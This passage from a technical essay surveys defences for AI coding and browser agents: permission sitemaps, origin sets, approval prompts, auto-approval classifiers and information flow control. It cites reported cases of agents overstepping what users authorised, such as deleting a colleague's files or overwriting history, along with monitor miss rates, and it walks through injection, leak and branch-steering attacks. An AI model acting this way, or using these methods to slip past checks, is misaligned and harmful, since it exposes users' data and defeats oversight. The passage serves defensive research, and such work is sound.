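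Meng and colleagues therefore replaced the model with scripts, one for each of the 12 GitLab goals, that carried out the attacker's steps directly in the browser, as a fully hijacked agent might. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one. CELLMATE chose policies for reading and writing issues based on the task descriptions, and enforcing them blocked all 12 scripts.

Every script needed an action that the policies forbade, such as creating an access token, so the experiment shows that the extension enforces its rules in a real browser. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't estimate how many attacks CELLMATE would stop in general use. They left out WASP's forum goals because most involve posting abuse or scams, which an agent can do with its permission to comment.

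Better evidence for the sitemap comes from COBRA, a later defence that uses a modified version of CELLMATE's proxy and shares an author with CELLMATE. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* on 19 WASP attacks that required a forbidden request. Rules that could only name permitted hosts blocked the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 attacks within the permitted site succeeded. With CELLMATE's sitemaps for the two sites, COBRA blocked all 19 and the agent still completed every legitimate task. WASP's other two attacks depended on the wording of a permitted comment, so neither kind of rule applied.

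The extension adds little overhead and uses about 25 MB of memory. Over 30 trials of an 11-step visit to GitLab, the average time rose from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with 100 sitemap entries (7.25%) and to 16.02 with 300 (15%). The added time is less than a fifth of a second per step, which hardly matters when the agent also waits for a model before each action.

### What CELLMATE needs from websites

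Few websites publish anything like an agent sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect this to change because developers already maintain similar files, such as rules about which scripts a page may load and instructions for search engine crawlers. They also argue that website owners want to protect their users. Zingrillo and colleagues are less sure, since owners who earn money from advertising may prefer human visitors and not want to help agents.

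Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will soon offer MCP servers instead, and point out that most sites took about two decades to adopt TLS. Sitemaps may also spread slowly, but they should be easier to adopt because they require no change to the website and outsiders can write them.

Software can also draft sitemaps for people to review. Zingrillo and colleagues built a program called MESA that does this by exploring the site. Its uncorrected drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 26 tasks on the Reddit-like forum and 18 of 25 tasks on other websites. Of those 18 tasks on other websites, COBRA had completed 11 with rules that named only hosts, and it completed 10 of the 11 again when it enforced the drafts.

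When a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, CELLMATE falls back to the browser's existing protection, so an action that the developers forgot to list would apparently go through on an approved site. COBRA instead rejects any request on an approved site that the plan didn't select from the sitemap, so a gap stops the agent from working. COBRA's default seems better for an account that contains anything valuable.

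Meng and colleagues reply that falling back leaves users no worse off than today, because the model's own resistance to injection still applies. That is a fair comparison with an unprotected browser, but a user who has just approved a dialog listing two permissions may reasonably believe the agent has only those two, and so trust it with a more sensitive account.

Some websites also exchange data over *WebSockets*, connections that stay open and carry messages in both directions. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages, which are often in a site's own private format. If a collaborative editor sends its changes this way, a rule against deleting text would have no effect.

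### What it needs from users and browsers

It is easy to name the website in advance for a task like "comment on this GitHub issue", but impossible for "find me the cheapest flight", because choosing the websites is part of that task. CELLMATE also handles one request at a time, so it has no method yet for adjusting permissions over a long conversation.

CELLMATE also trusts the user's prompt. In Anthropic's red-team exercise, the employee pasted in a prompt that an attacker had written. CELLMATE would choose permissions to suit such a prompt, so the confirmation dialog would be the only safeguard.

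The browser must be trustworthy as well. Other Chrome extensions that intercept requests could interfere with CELLMATE, so they must be blocked, and the agent must not be able to change browser settings or use developer tools. A company can enforce both restrictions through Chrome's administrator policies. Building the checks into Chrome itself would give the strongest guarantee, but that requires Google's help or a custom browser. CELLMATE doesn't cover shell commands, so the developer in the GitHub example still needs the file and network rules.

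Meng and colleagues say that fixed permissions block every attack that works by manipulating the page. Zingrillo and colleagues object that a fixed set can be too broad at a given moment. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund an order if the item arrived broken and otherwise to decline the claim. A fixed set must allow both actions from the start, so a misleading page can steer the agent to the wrong one. COBRA attaches permissions to each branch of a plan and withdraws them when the agent leaves that branch. If only untrusted text could settle which branch applies, COBRA is designed to ask the user before starting.

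The COBRA paper includes its own benchmark of 199 attacks designed around this problem, and COBRA blocked all of them. Of the 74 attacks that could be run on an earlier system with fixed plans, about 88% succeeded. The paper didn't test CELLMATE alone. The extra control also means COBRA completes fewer tasks, because planning every branch before seeing a page is hard. With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent.

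### Restricting the page instead

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for sitemaps by restricting what the agent can read and click on each page. A web page is a tree of nested elements, and most buttons sit inside elements that the site's developers wrote. To decide whether the task needs a button, Prismata gives a model the user's task, the button's text and the chain of elements around it. The model gets no other part of the page, so an injection in a product review can't influence its decision about a "change password" button elsewhere.

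A separate check looks for text from strangers, working inwards from the outermost element. When it finds a label such as "Customer reviews", it marks everything in the labelled element as untrusted before reading any of it. Prismata then uses ordinary code to hide that text, or to let the agent read it but not click anything in it.

Prismata reduced the average success rate of the main attacks that Villa and colleagues tried from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. In their survey of more than 1,500 popular websites, about 0.1% of the paths to buttons and links contained untrusted text with no warning label before it.

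Prismata has a large practical advantage because it works on sites that will never publish a sitemap. But it relies on a model's output for every button, and it checks only text, so it doesn't protect an agent that works from screenshots. CELLMATE uses a model once, before the task starts, and shows the user the result. A reviewed sitemap is the stronger way to protect a bank account or a company's code, while Prismata is more realistic for an agent that visits many different sites.

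### What Chrome, Atlas and Brave enforce

None of the main commercial browser agents documents controls as fine-grained as CELLMATE's. Browser makers mostly limit which sites the agent can use or which logins it has. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that it had exploited weak isolation in several AI browsers, in some cases to leak data from one website to another.

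Chrome takes the first approach. Its agent feature, auto browse, works in the user's own browser with the user's logins. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reports that Google extended it on 4 December to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes *Agent Origin Sets*, Google's design for restricting the agent. An origin is essentially the first part of a web address, such as `https://github.com`. For each task, a gating function that doesn't read web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent can only read content from origins in one set, but can also click and type on those in the other. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including embedded adverts from unrelated origins.

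The distinction between reading and writing is useful when an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a supermarket cart, because it doesn't need to type anything on the recipe site. But the version Google first released tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud also describes auto browse as limited to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't say whether it now separates read-only origins from those where the agent can also act.

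Origin sets would stop a GitHub issue from sending the agent to Hacker News if the gating function left Hacker News out. They can't stop the agent from opening a private repository on GitHub, because the repository has the same origin as the public issue. Similarly, 14 same-site attacks got past COBRA's host rules. For such cases, Chrome uses a second model, which doesn't read the page, to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The agent is also meant to ask before it buys something or sends a message. Unlike a sitemap rule, these layers depend on a model's judgment about each action.

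Google engineers have also proposed browser-level permissions. According to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026), an agent in a restricted session would need authorisation to navigate, click or run scripts. A user could let it browse a shop but not open an outside payment site. As of late November, this was a prototype, and it does not close the semantic gap. 凤凰网's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026) reports that the system can't identify what individual buttons do, so an agent could still press "delete" on a site where it is allowed to click.

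OpenAI's browser, Atlas, can run its agent logged out. In that mode, the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies, the small files that prove a login, so websites don't recognize it as the user. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent can't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it pauses to make sure the user is watching. Zenity Labs found that Atlas makes the user's first choice of mode the default, so someone who first chose to stay logged in may keep using that mode without thinking.

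Brave creates a separate browser profile for its agent, with its own cookies and site data. The agent starts without the user's logins, and the user can then add just the ones a task needs. Brave decided against asking for permission on each website because it expects people to learn to ignore frequent prompts. In May 2026, the feature was still an early test that users had to switch on.

An agent can also use a browser on someone else's computer. ChatGPT agent uses one on OpenAI's servers, and the user can take control to type a password. Running the browser remotely protects the files and saved logins on the user's own machine, but logging in to a site there gives the agent the same access as logging in anywhere else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns that a malicious comment could direct the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. The remote browser does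 nothing to prevent this if the user has logged in to Gmail there. OpenAI advises users to avoid sensitive logins or log out afterwards.

### A browser policy for the GitHub task

The developer's agent needs to read one public issue and post one reply. Two attacks through the browser show how the options differ. In the first, the attacker writes instructions in the issue for the agent to fetch the developer's email address from Hacker News. In the second, the instructions are to copy code from a private repository into the public reply.

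| Arrangement | Email address on Hacker News | Private repository on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Usual browser, limited to GitHub's origin | Protected | Exposed |
| Logged-out browser | Protected | Protected, but the agent can't post |
| Separate or remote browser, logged in only to the developer's usual GitHub account | Protected | Exposed |
| Separate browser, logged in to a second GitHub account without private access | Protected | Protected |
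| CELLMATE with a policy for this issue only | Protected | Protected |

Using the second account is the simplest way to protect both and still let the agent post. Anyone can normally comment on a public issue, so this account needs no special rights, and the reply will appear under its name. If an attacker takes over the agent, the damage is limited to what that account can do.

With CELLMATE, the policy has to specify the repository. A general permission to read and write issues, like the one in the GitLab test, would let the agent read issues in private repositories and repeat them in public. In plain words, the policy should be:

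```
allow  ReadIssue       if repository = acme/shop and issue = 212
allow  CommentOnIssue  if repository = acme/shop and issue = 212, once
deny   every other action on github.com
deny   every other site, except hosts that GitHub's pages need
```

The developer would probably have to write the sitemap entries too, and update them as GitHub changes its pages. That isn't worth the effort for this task, because the four-line egress policy gives the agent the same two abilities through the shell. A logged-in browser makes more sense for websites that have no interface for programs.

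## Deciding who may approve exceptions

Any policy written before a task will sometimes block an action the task needs. For example, the GitHub issue might link to an error log on a website that the four-line egress policy blocks. The agent can ask the user to approve each blocked action, or the user can set the permissions once before the task, as in CELLMATE. A second model can decide in the user's place, or an administrator can decide in advance which exceptions to allow. The strictest option is to allow no exceptions, so the blocked action fails and the agent finds another way or stops.

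### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Both figures count every prompt, and most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those plans were probably poor, but users clearly do say no when asked about the work itself.

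Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The true rate for developers at work may be higher, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic alternative to prompts, but it would have to be several times higher for prompts to be much of a defence.

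Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 users, found that people may also not notice their attention slipping.

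Many users make exceptions permanent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Most of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the operating-system sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, though this figure doesn't directly measure harm. An agent that used to ask 100 times would now ask 16 times, mostly about actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Those requests deserve more attention, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they get it.

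### When a prompt informs the user

An approval prompt is useful if the user can tell what the action will do and knows whether they want it done. Many prompts don't meet the first condition because they show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear.

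In a case like that, the prompt mainly shifts blame to the user, who is recorded as having agreed even though nobody checked what the script would do.

Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to how well the user can oversee the agent. A programmer can at least read a short shell command and often knows which files it should touch, but an office worker usually can't. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. When judging an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks, an administrator should set a boundary that is always on.

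Office workers should still see some prompts, because someone in accounts may know better than any programmer whether the quarterly budget should go to a particular outside address. The prompt has to name the file and the recipient, and the sandbox has to ensure that the approved action is the one that runs. Programmers also benefit from having something concrete to check. In the developer survey, those who inspected diffs (line-by-line listings of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

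However, people answer even plain questions about data poorly. In a later study, the IsolateGPT researchers and a new co-author asked 205 people in the United States what data a hypothetical assistant could share with various tools (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*). A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning to be careful. Participants shared the unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they saw that it didn't.

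Participants were more careful with data that sounds private. They withheld social security numbers in 46% of cases, even from tasks that needed them, and gave out the name of a chat workspace needlessly in 89%. Many seem to have judged data by how sensitive it felt, whereas least privilege depends on whether the task needs it. The requests were hypothetical, so people might be stricter with their real data.

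### How many attacks would users let through?

In IsolateGPT's test, 7.6% of the 1,598 attacks reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, so their success could depend on the user's decision. If users approve a fraction *q* of these dialogs, at most 7.6% × *q* of the attacks succeed. Some approved attacks would still fail because they need another approval or because the model makes a mistake.

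| Share of warned dialogs approved (*q*) | Where a value like this comes from | Attacks that succeed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A user who always refuses | 0% |
| 10% | A very careful user | 0.8% |
| 38% | People sharing data they knew was unnecessary | 2.9% |
| 78% | People sharing data they wrongly thought was needed | 5.9% |
| 86.4% | Paid testers shown a dangerous command | 6.6% |
| 100% | A user who always approves | 7.6% |

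The three values from studies are only there for scale, since none of those studies used IsolateGPT's dialogs.

*q* is the approval rate for attacks, so Anthropic's 93%, an average over all prompts, can't be substituted for it. Doing so would give 7.1%. If a user sees 1,000 prompts and one comes from an attack, the decision on that prompt changes the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so a 93% average is compatible with a *q* of 0 or 1. IsolateGPT's dialogs also carried warnings, which should make users refuse them more often than ordinary prompts.

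### How automatic approval works and what it misses

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making *auto mode* the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not web pages, tool output or the agent's explanations, so hostile text can't reach it directly and the agent can't argue for an action. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a second pass reasons about what was flagged. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

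Anthropic measured its two best-known error rates for this system on different sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

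Codex has a similar feature, but its reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval decision. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent had to stop and ask a person about only three of those seven. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI's researchers say it does not guarantee security.

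Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, provide an independent test of both products and of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Their miss rates are far worse than the companies' own:

| Checker | Tested on | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
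| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping (OpenAI) | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections (OpenAI) | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions after vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Codex | 84 such actions | 93% |
| Qwen Code | 35 such actions | 80% |

The gap arises because most of the broken rules were never stated. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark whose requests are deliberately vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allows it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger checker can't reliably enforce a rule nobody has stated,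 and switching to stronger models gave no real improvement.

When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files the agent could change and where, the checkers missed only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents redid the tasks with that sentence, none attempted anything out of scope. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than what most users would write. Codex still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

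This is a good argument for asking the user to confirm once, before the task starts. The user is then thinking about the whole job, and every later check can use what they confirmed. This confirmation can't cover needs that only appear partway through.

The classifier still looks much better than a person clicking through prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Someone who reads every command carefully may do better, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

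Another approach is to predict the user's own answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model that learns from a person's past decisions and those of similar people. It matched 85.1% of decisions but granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of the requests to the user. For new users with no history, its accuracy was 66.9%. Always granting access would have scored 69%, the share of requests in the data that people granted. Even a perfect predictor would grant every needless permission that the user would have granted.

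### Fixed rules and no exceptions

Some requests should always be refused during a task, however good the reason sounds. Claude Code's auto mode has *hard denies* for these, which include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is designed to refuse even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own rules. Codex can go further, because setting its approval policy to "never" leaves nothing for a person or a reviewer to approve, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

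According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can't switch on auto mode or turn off the permission checks. Otherwise, a stranger could use a repository's settings to control how closely the agent working on it was supervised.

The main risk of a strict boundary is that people abandon it. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access, or write rules that let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. An administrator who wants a fixed rule has to stop users from turning it off and give them a reasonable way to get the policy changed. It's best to change the policy between tasks, when nobody needs a quick approval to finish a job.

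For the GitHub task, the developer could divide the decisions like this:

| The agent wants to | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read an error log on another website | The developer, who can download it and put it in the scratch folder |
| Post a second comment | The developer, after seeing the full text and the name of the repository |
| Install a new package | The developer, at the next set-up |
| Read the cloud key or run a command outside the sandbox | Nobody, because a fixed rule refuses |

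If an office worker is using the agent, an administrator should decide about packages instead. The worker could still approve the comment, since that only requires reading it.

None of these decisions needs a classifier, but one would be useful as an extra check on actions the policy already allows, such as a first comment that contains unpublished code. Used this way, it can block an action but can't widen the agent's access, so the file and network rules still apply when it misses something.

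## Harm done with tools the agent is allowed to use

An agent's first comment could contain unpublished code without breaking any of the developer's rules. Fixing the sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because nothing in the sandbox would have failed.

Call the set of actions that a policy permits *P*. A working sandbox guarantees that every action the agent carries out belongs to *P*. It doesn't guarantee that a series of those actions is harmless. If *H(s)* is the harm that a sequence of actions *s* does, the worst-case damage under the policy is:

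*D(P)* = the largest *H(s)* for any sequence *s* made only of actions in *P*

Removing actions from *P* can never raise *D(P)*, because every remaining sequence was already possible. This is the basic argument for least privilege. But *D(P)* can be high even when each action in *P* is harmless by itself.

### A leak made of permitted steps

Suppose the company also has a private repository, `acme/payments`, whose issues name customers and describe an unfixed security flaw. The developer asks the agent to check whether the private issues mention the bug in public issue 212, then answer issue 212. Besides reading issue 212, the agent now needs permission to read the private issues and comment on the public one.

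An attacker has added a note to issue 212 asking the maintainers to paste in any related internal reports. The agent finds the report about the unfixed flaw and quotes it in its reply. The proxy approves both the request to read the report and the request to post the reply, so the flaw becomes public.

As with the lethal trifecta, removing either permission would stop this leak. An agent with both can cause the leak only if it reads before it comments. A check that looks at one request at a time can't detect that order, because the permission to comment is the same either way.

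The theft of files from Cowork worked the same way, since the agent was allowed both to read the folder and to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic notes that after a theft like this, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so an investigator would have nothing to find. The leak could also happen without an attacker, because an agent trying to write a thorough answer might quote the private report unprompted.

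### What each remedy does to the leak and the task

| Remedy | The leak | The task |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to read private issues | Impossible | The reply can't mention whether the company knows of the bug |
| Remove the permission to comment | Impossible through GitHub | The developer has to write the reply from the agent's findings |
| Use two sessions that exchange only a question and a yes or no | One bit per question | The reply can confirm a known bug but can't explain it |
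| Allow only four fixed replies | Two bits per comment | The same, in stock phrases |
| Hold the comment until the developer approves it | Possible if the developer misses it | Complete, but later and with more work |

Splitting the work between sessions helps only if the channel between them is narrow, like the error code that two agents exchanged in the earlier example. If the private session returns only yes or no, an attacker who controls the public session has to extract information one question at a time. Twenty well-chosen questions can still pick out one possibility in a million, so the developer should also limit the number of questions.

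A policy can also restrict a tool's arguments. For a tool that comments on issues, the policy can easily fix the repository and the issue number, but the body of the comment is free text. If the agent must choose one of four prepared replies, each comment carries at most two bits. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters holds 240 bits, so leaking it would take at least 120 comments. With a limit of one comment, the attacker learns almost nothing about the key. But two bits are enough to convey "we know about this and haven't fixed it", which could be what the attacker wants to know.

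Delay is most useful for actions that somebody can undo. A sandbox can turn a deletion into a move to a holding folder that the agent can't empty, and Cowork's no-delete mounts already prevent the simplest kind of loss, outright deletion. Version control protects code in a similar way, because the agent commits to a separate branch and nothing reaches users until a person merges it. Payments and emails have no built-in undo, so the sandbox has to hold them in a queue and release them only after a check.

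A disclosure can't be undone. The developer can delete a comment, but GitHub has already emailed it to everyone who follows the issue. So the delay must come before posting, and it helps only if someone reads the text in the meantime and recognises that a sentence came from a private issue. People are poor at reviewing approval prompts, so the queue should show where the agent got its material next to the text.

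### Rules on arguments that tighten as the agent works

Someone has to write all these rules, and the right ones may depend on what the agent finds. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that generates rules about tools and their arguments, then revises them during the task. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
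2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding three tools.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`. The model now proposes allowing Slack messages only to `alice`.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model may be fooled and propose adding the tool for sending email.

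Progent uses a *solver*, a program that decides logical formulas, instead of relying on the model to check whether the new policy permits any call that the old one blocked. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P′* automatically only when *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*. Step 3 passes this test, but steps 2 and 4 would allow calls that the old policy blocked, so someone must approve them.

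On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system automatically approve every expansion of the policy. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never updated, and zero when a person reviewed each policy. On another benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

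*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver addresses the problem with updates, provided that whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones, but it can't fix a policy that was too broad from the start.

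Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the least privilege the task needs, and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into choosing its product from several valid options. The leak through issue 212 is another such case. In the Slack example, the policy fixes the recipient but doesn't restrict the message's content, and a rule for the GitHub comment would presumably do the same. Progent could stop the leak by withdrawing the permission to comment once the agent had read a private issue, which would count as narrowing, but then the agent couldn't post its answer.

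### Separating the plan from the data

*Information flow control* tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. The agent's permission to post a comment can then depend on what the comment contains, or at least on what data the agent used to write it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, starts by protecting the plan. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with two language models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program, before anyone has opened a web page or an email. An interpreter then runs the program. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which can return a value but can't call tools or change the program. For the GitHub task, the program might look like this:

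```
issue   = read_issue("acme/shop", 212)
code    = ask(issue, "Which error code does this report?")
reports = search_issues("acme/payments", code)
known   = ask(reports, "Is this the same bug? Yes or no")
comment("acme/shop", 212, prepared_reply[known])
```

Nothing in issue 212 can add a sixth line to the plan. Security researchers call this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that only the trusted plan determines which actions can run and in what order. The attacker can still influence the values those actions use, for example by naming a false error code.

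Control-flow integrity wouldn't prevent a leak that was part of the trusted plan. This would happen if the privileged model had written the last two lines to summarise the private reports with the quarantined model and then post the summary. CaMeL therefore also records each value's origins and permitted readers, and its interpreter can check them before a tool runs.

### How labels travel with data

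*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design built around these records. Fides gives every piece of data two labels. The *integrity* label shows whether the data is trusted, and the *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

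Fides checks the labels before each tool call, using two main rules:

- A *consequential* action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it.
- Data may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data.

In the GitHub example, anyone may read the public issue, but only the payments team may read the private one, so only that team may read a reply based on both. Fides would block the agent from posting such a reply on issue 212, where anyone could read it, regardless of how the attacker worded the request or whether the model noticed anything odd.

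Applied strictly, these rules soon stop an agent from doing anything. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, every later choice may depend on it and so counts as untrusted too. Fides therefore puts such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model about it and accept only an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The policy can make an exception for answers that small, which would let the developer's agent report that the bug is known.

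Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

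The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four areas, and adding label checks reduced this to 42%. Fides, which also hides text in variables, averaged 50%, 8 points more than the ordinary agent with checks. With o1, a stronger model that used the variables better, this lead grew to 16 points. Today's models would probably do better.

But some failures come from the rule, not the model. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. The rule requires Fides to block the payment because the file is untrusted. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

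The zero in the last column also depends on how the researchers labelled data and counted attacks. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data has no such list, and an attacker can exploit any source it wrongly marks as trusted. The researchers also didn't count attacks whose result the policy permits, such as posting a Slack message that contains no link and reveals nothing confidential. This is a fair test of whether the rules work, but the person whose account posted the message might still consider it an attack.

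Labels also allow a smaller leak. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues judge too restrictive to be practical.

### Why clicks are harder

CaMeL and Fides are harder to apply to agents that click on a screen, because both rely on tools with clear meanings and a click doesn't have one. The planner also has to write a complete program for a screen it has never seen.

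*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) deals with the planning problem by having the privileged model write a branch for each situation it can foresee. Before clicking, the program uses a quarantined model to check the screen against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible". Plans for operating a computer have about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in an average CaMeL plan for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never runs.

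The method works better than one might expect. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. In the protected design, with a separate planner, it completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The five-attempt figure overstates what a user would get unless they could tell which attempt had succeeded. An adaptation of Fides gave similar results on a smaller set of tasks, but it used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because it calls the planner again at every step. CaMeL used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

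Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own system by putting a fake cookie banner inside an advert. The plan already contained a step to find and dismiss cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advert and landed on the attacker's site. In this kind of attack, which they call *branch steering*, the attacker makes the agent take a branch that is already in the plan, without adding any instruction or new action.

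Neither of two defences fully stopped branch steering. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure caught simple adverts, which the structure labels as adverts, but missed more elaborate ones that could replace the label. Asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen failed against an advert with specially altered pixels. Branch steering is still much weaker than ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can reach only actions that the plan contains. Dismissing a banner is an easy target because nearly every plan includes it, but hijacking a bank transfer would require several coordinated deceptions that fit one particular plan.

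COBRA checks web requests and tool calls instead of clicks, but it still has to determine which values are trustworthy. When a user tells it to send an order to the saved delivery address, it requires the user to type the address, because an attacker might have changed the record. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks. COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value and none when the user told it to go ahead with the record on file. No attack succeeded in either condition, but most people would expect an assistant to be able to look up an address.

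### The UK institute's test

All these designs assume that the danger comes from untrusted data. In July 2026, a model did serious wrong without any.

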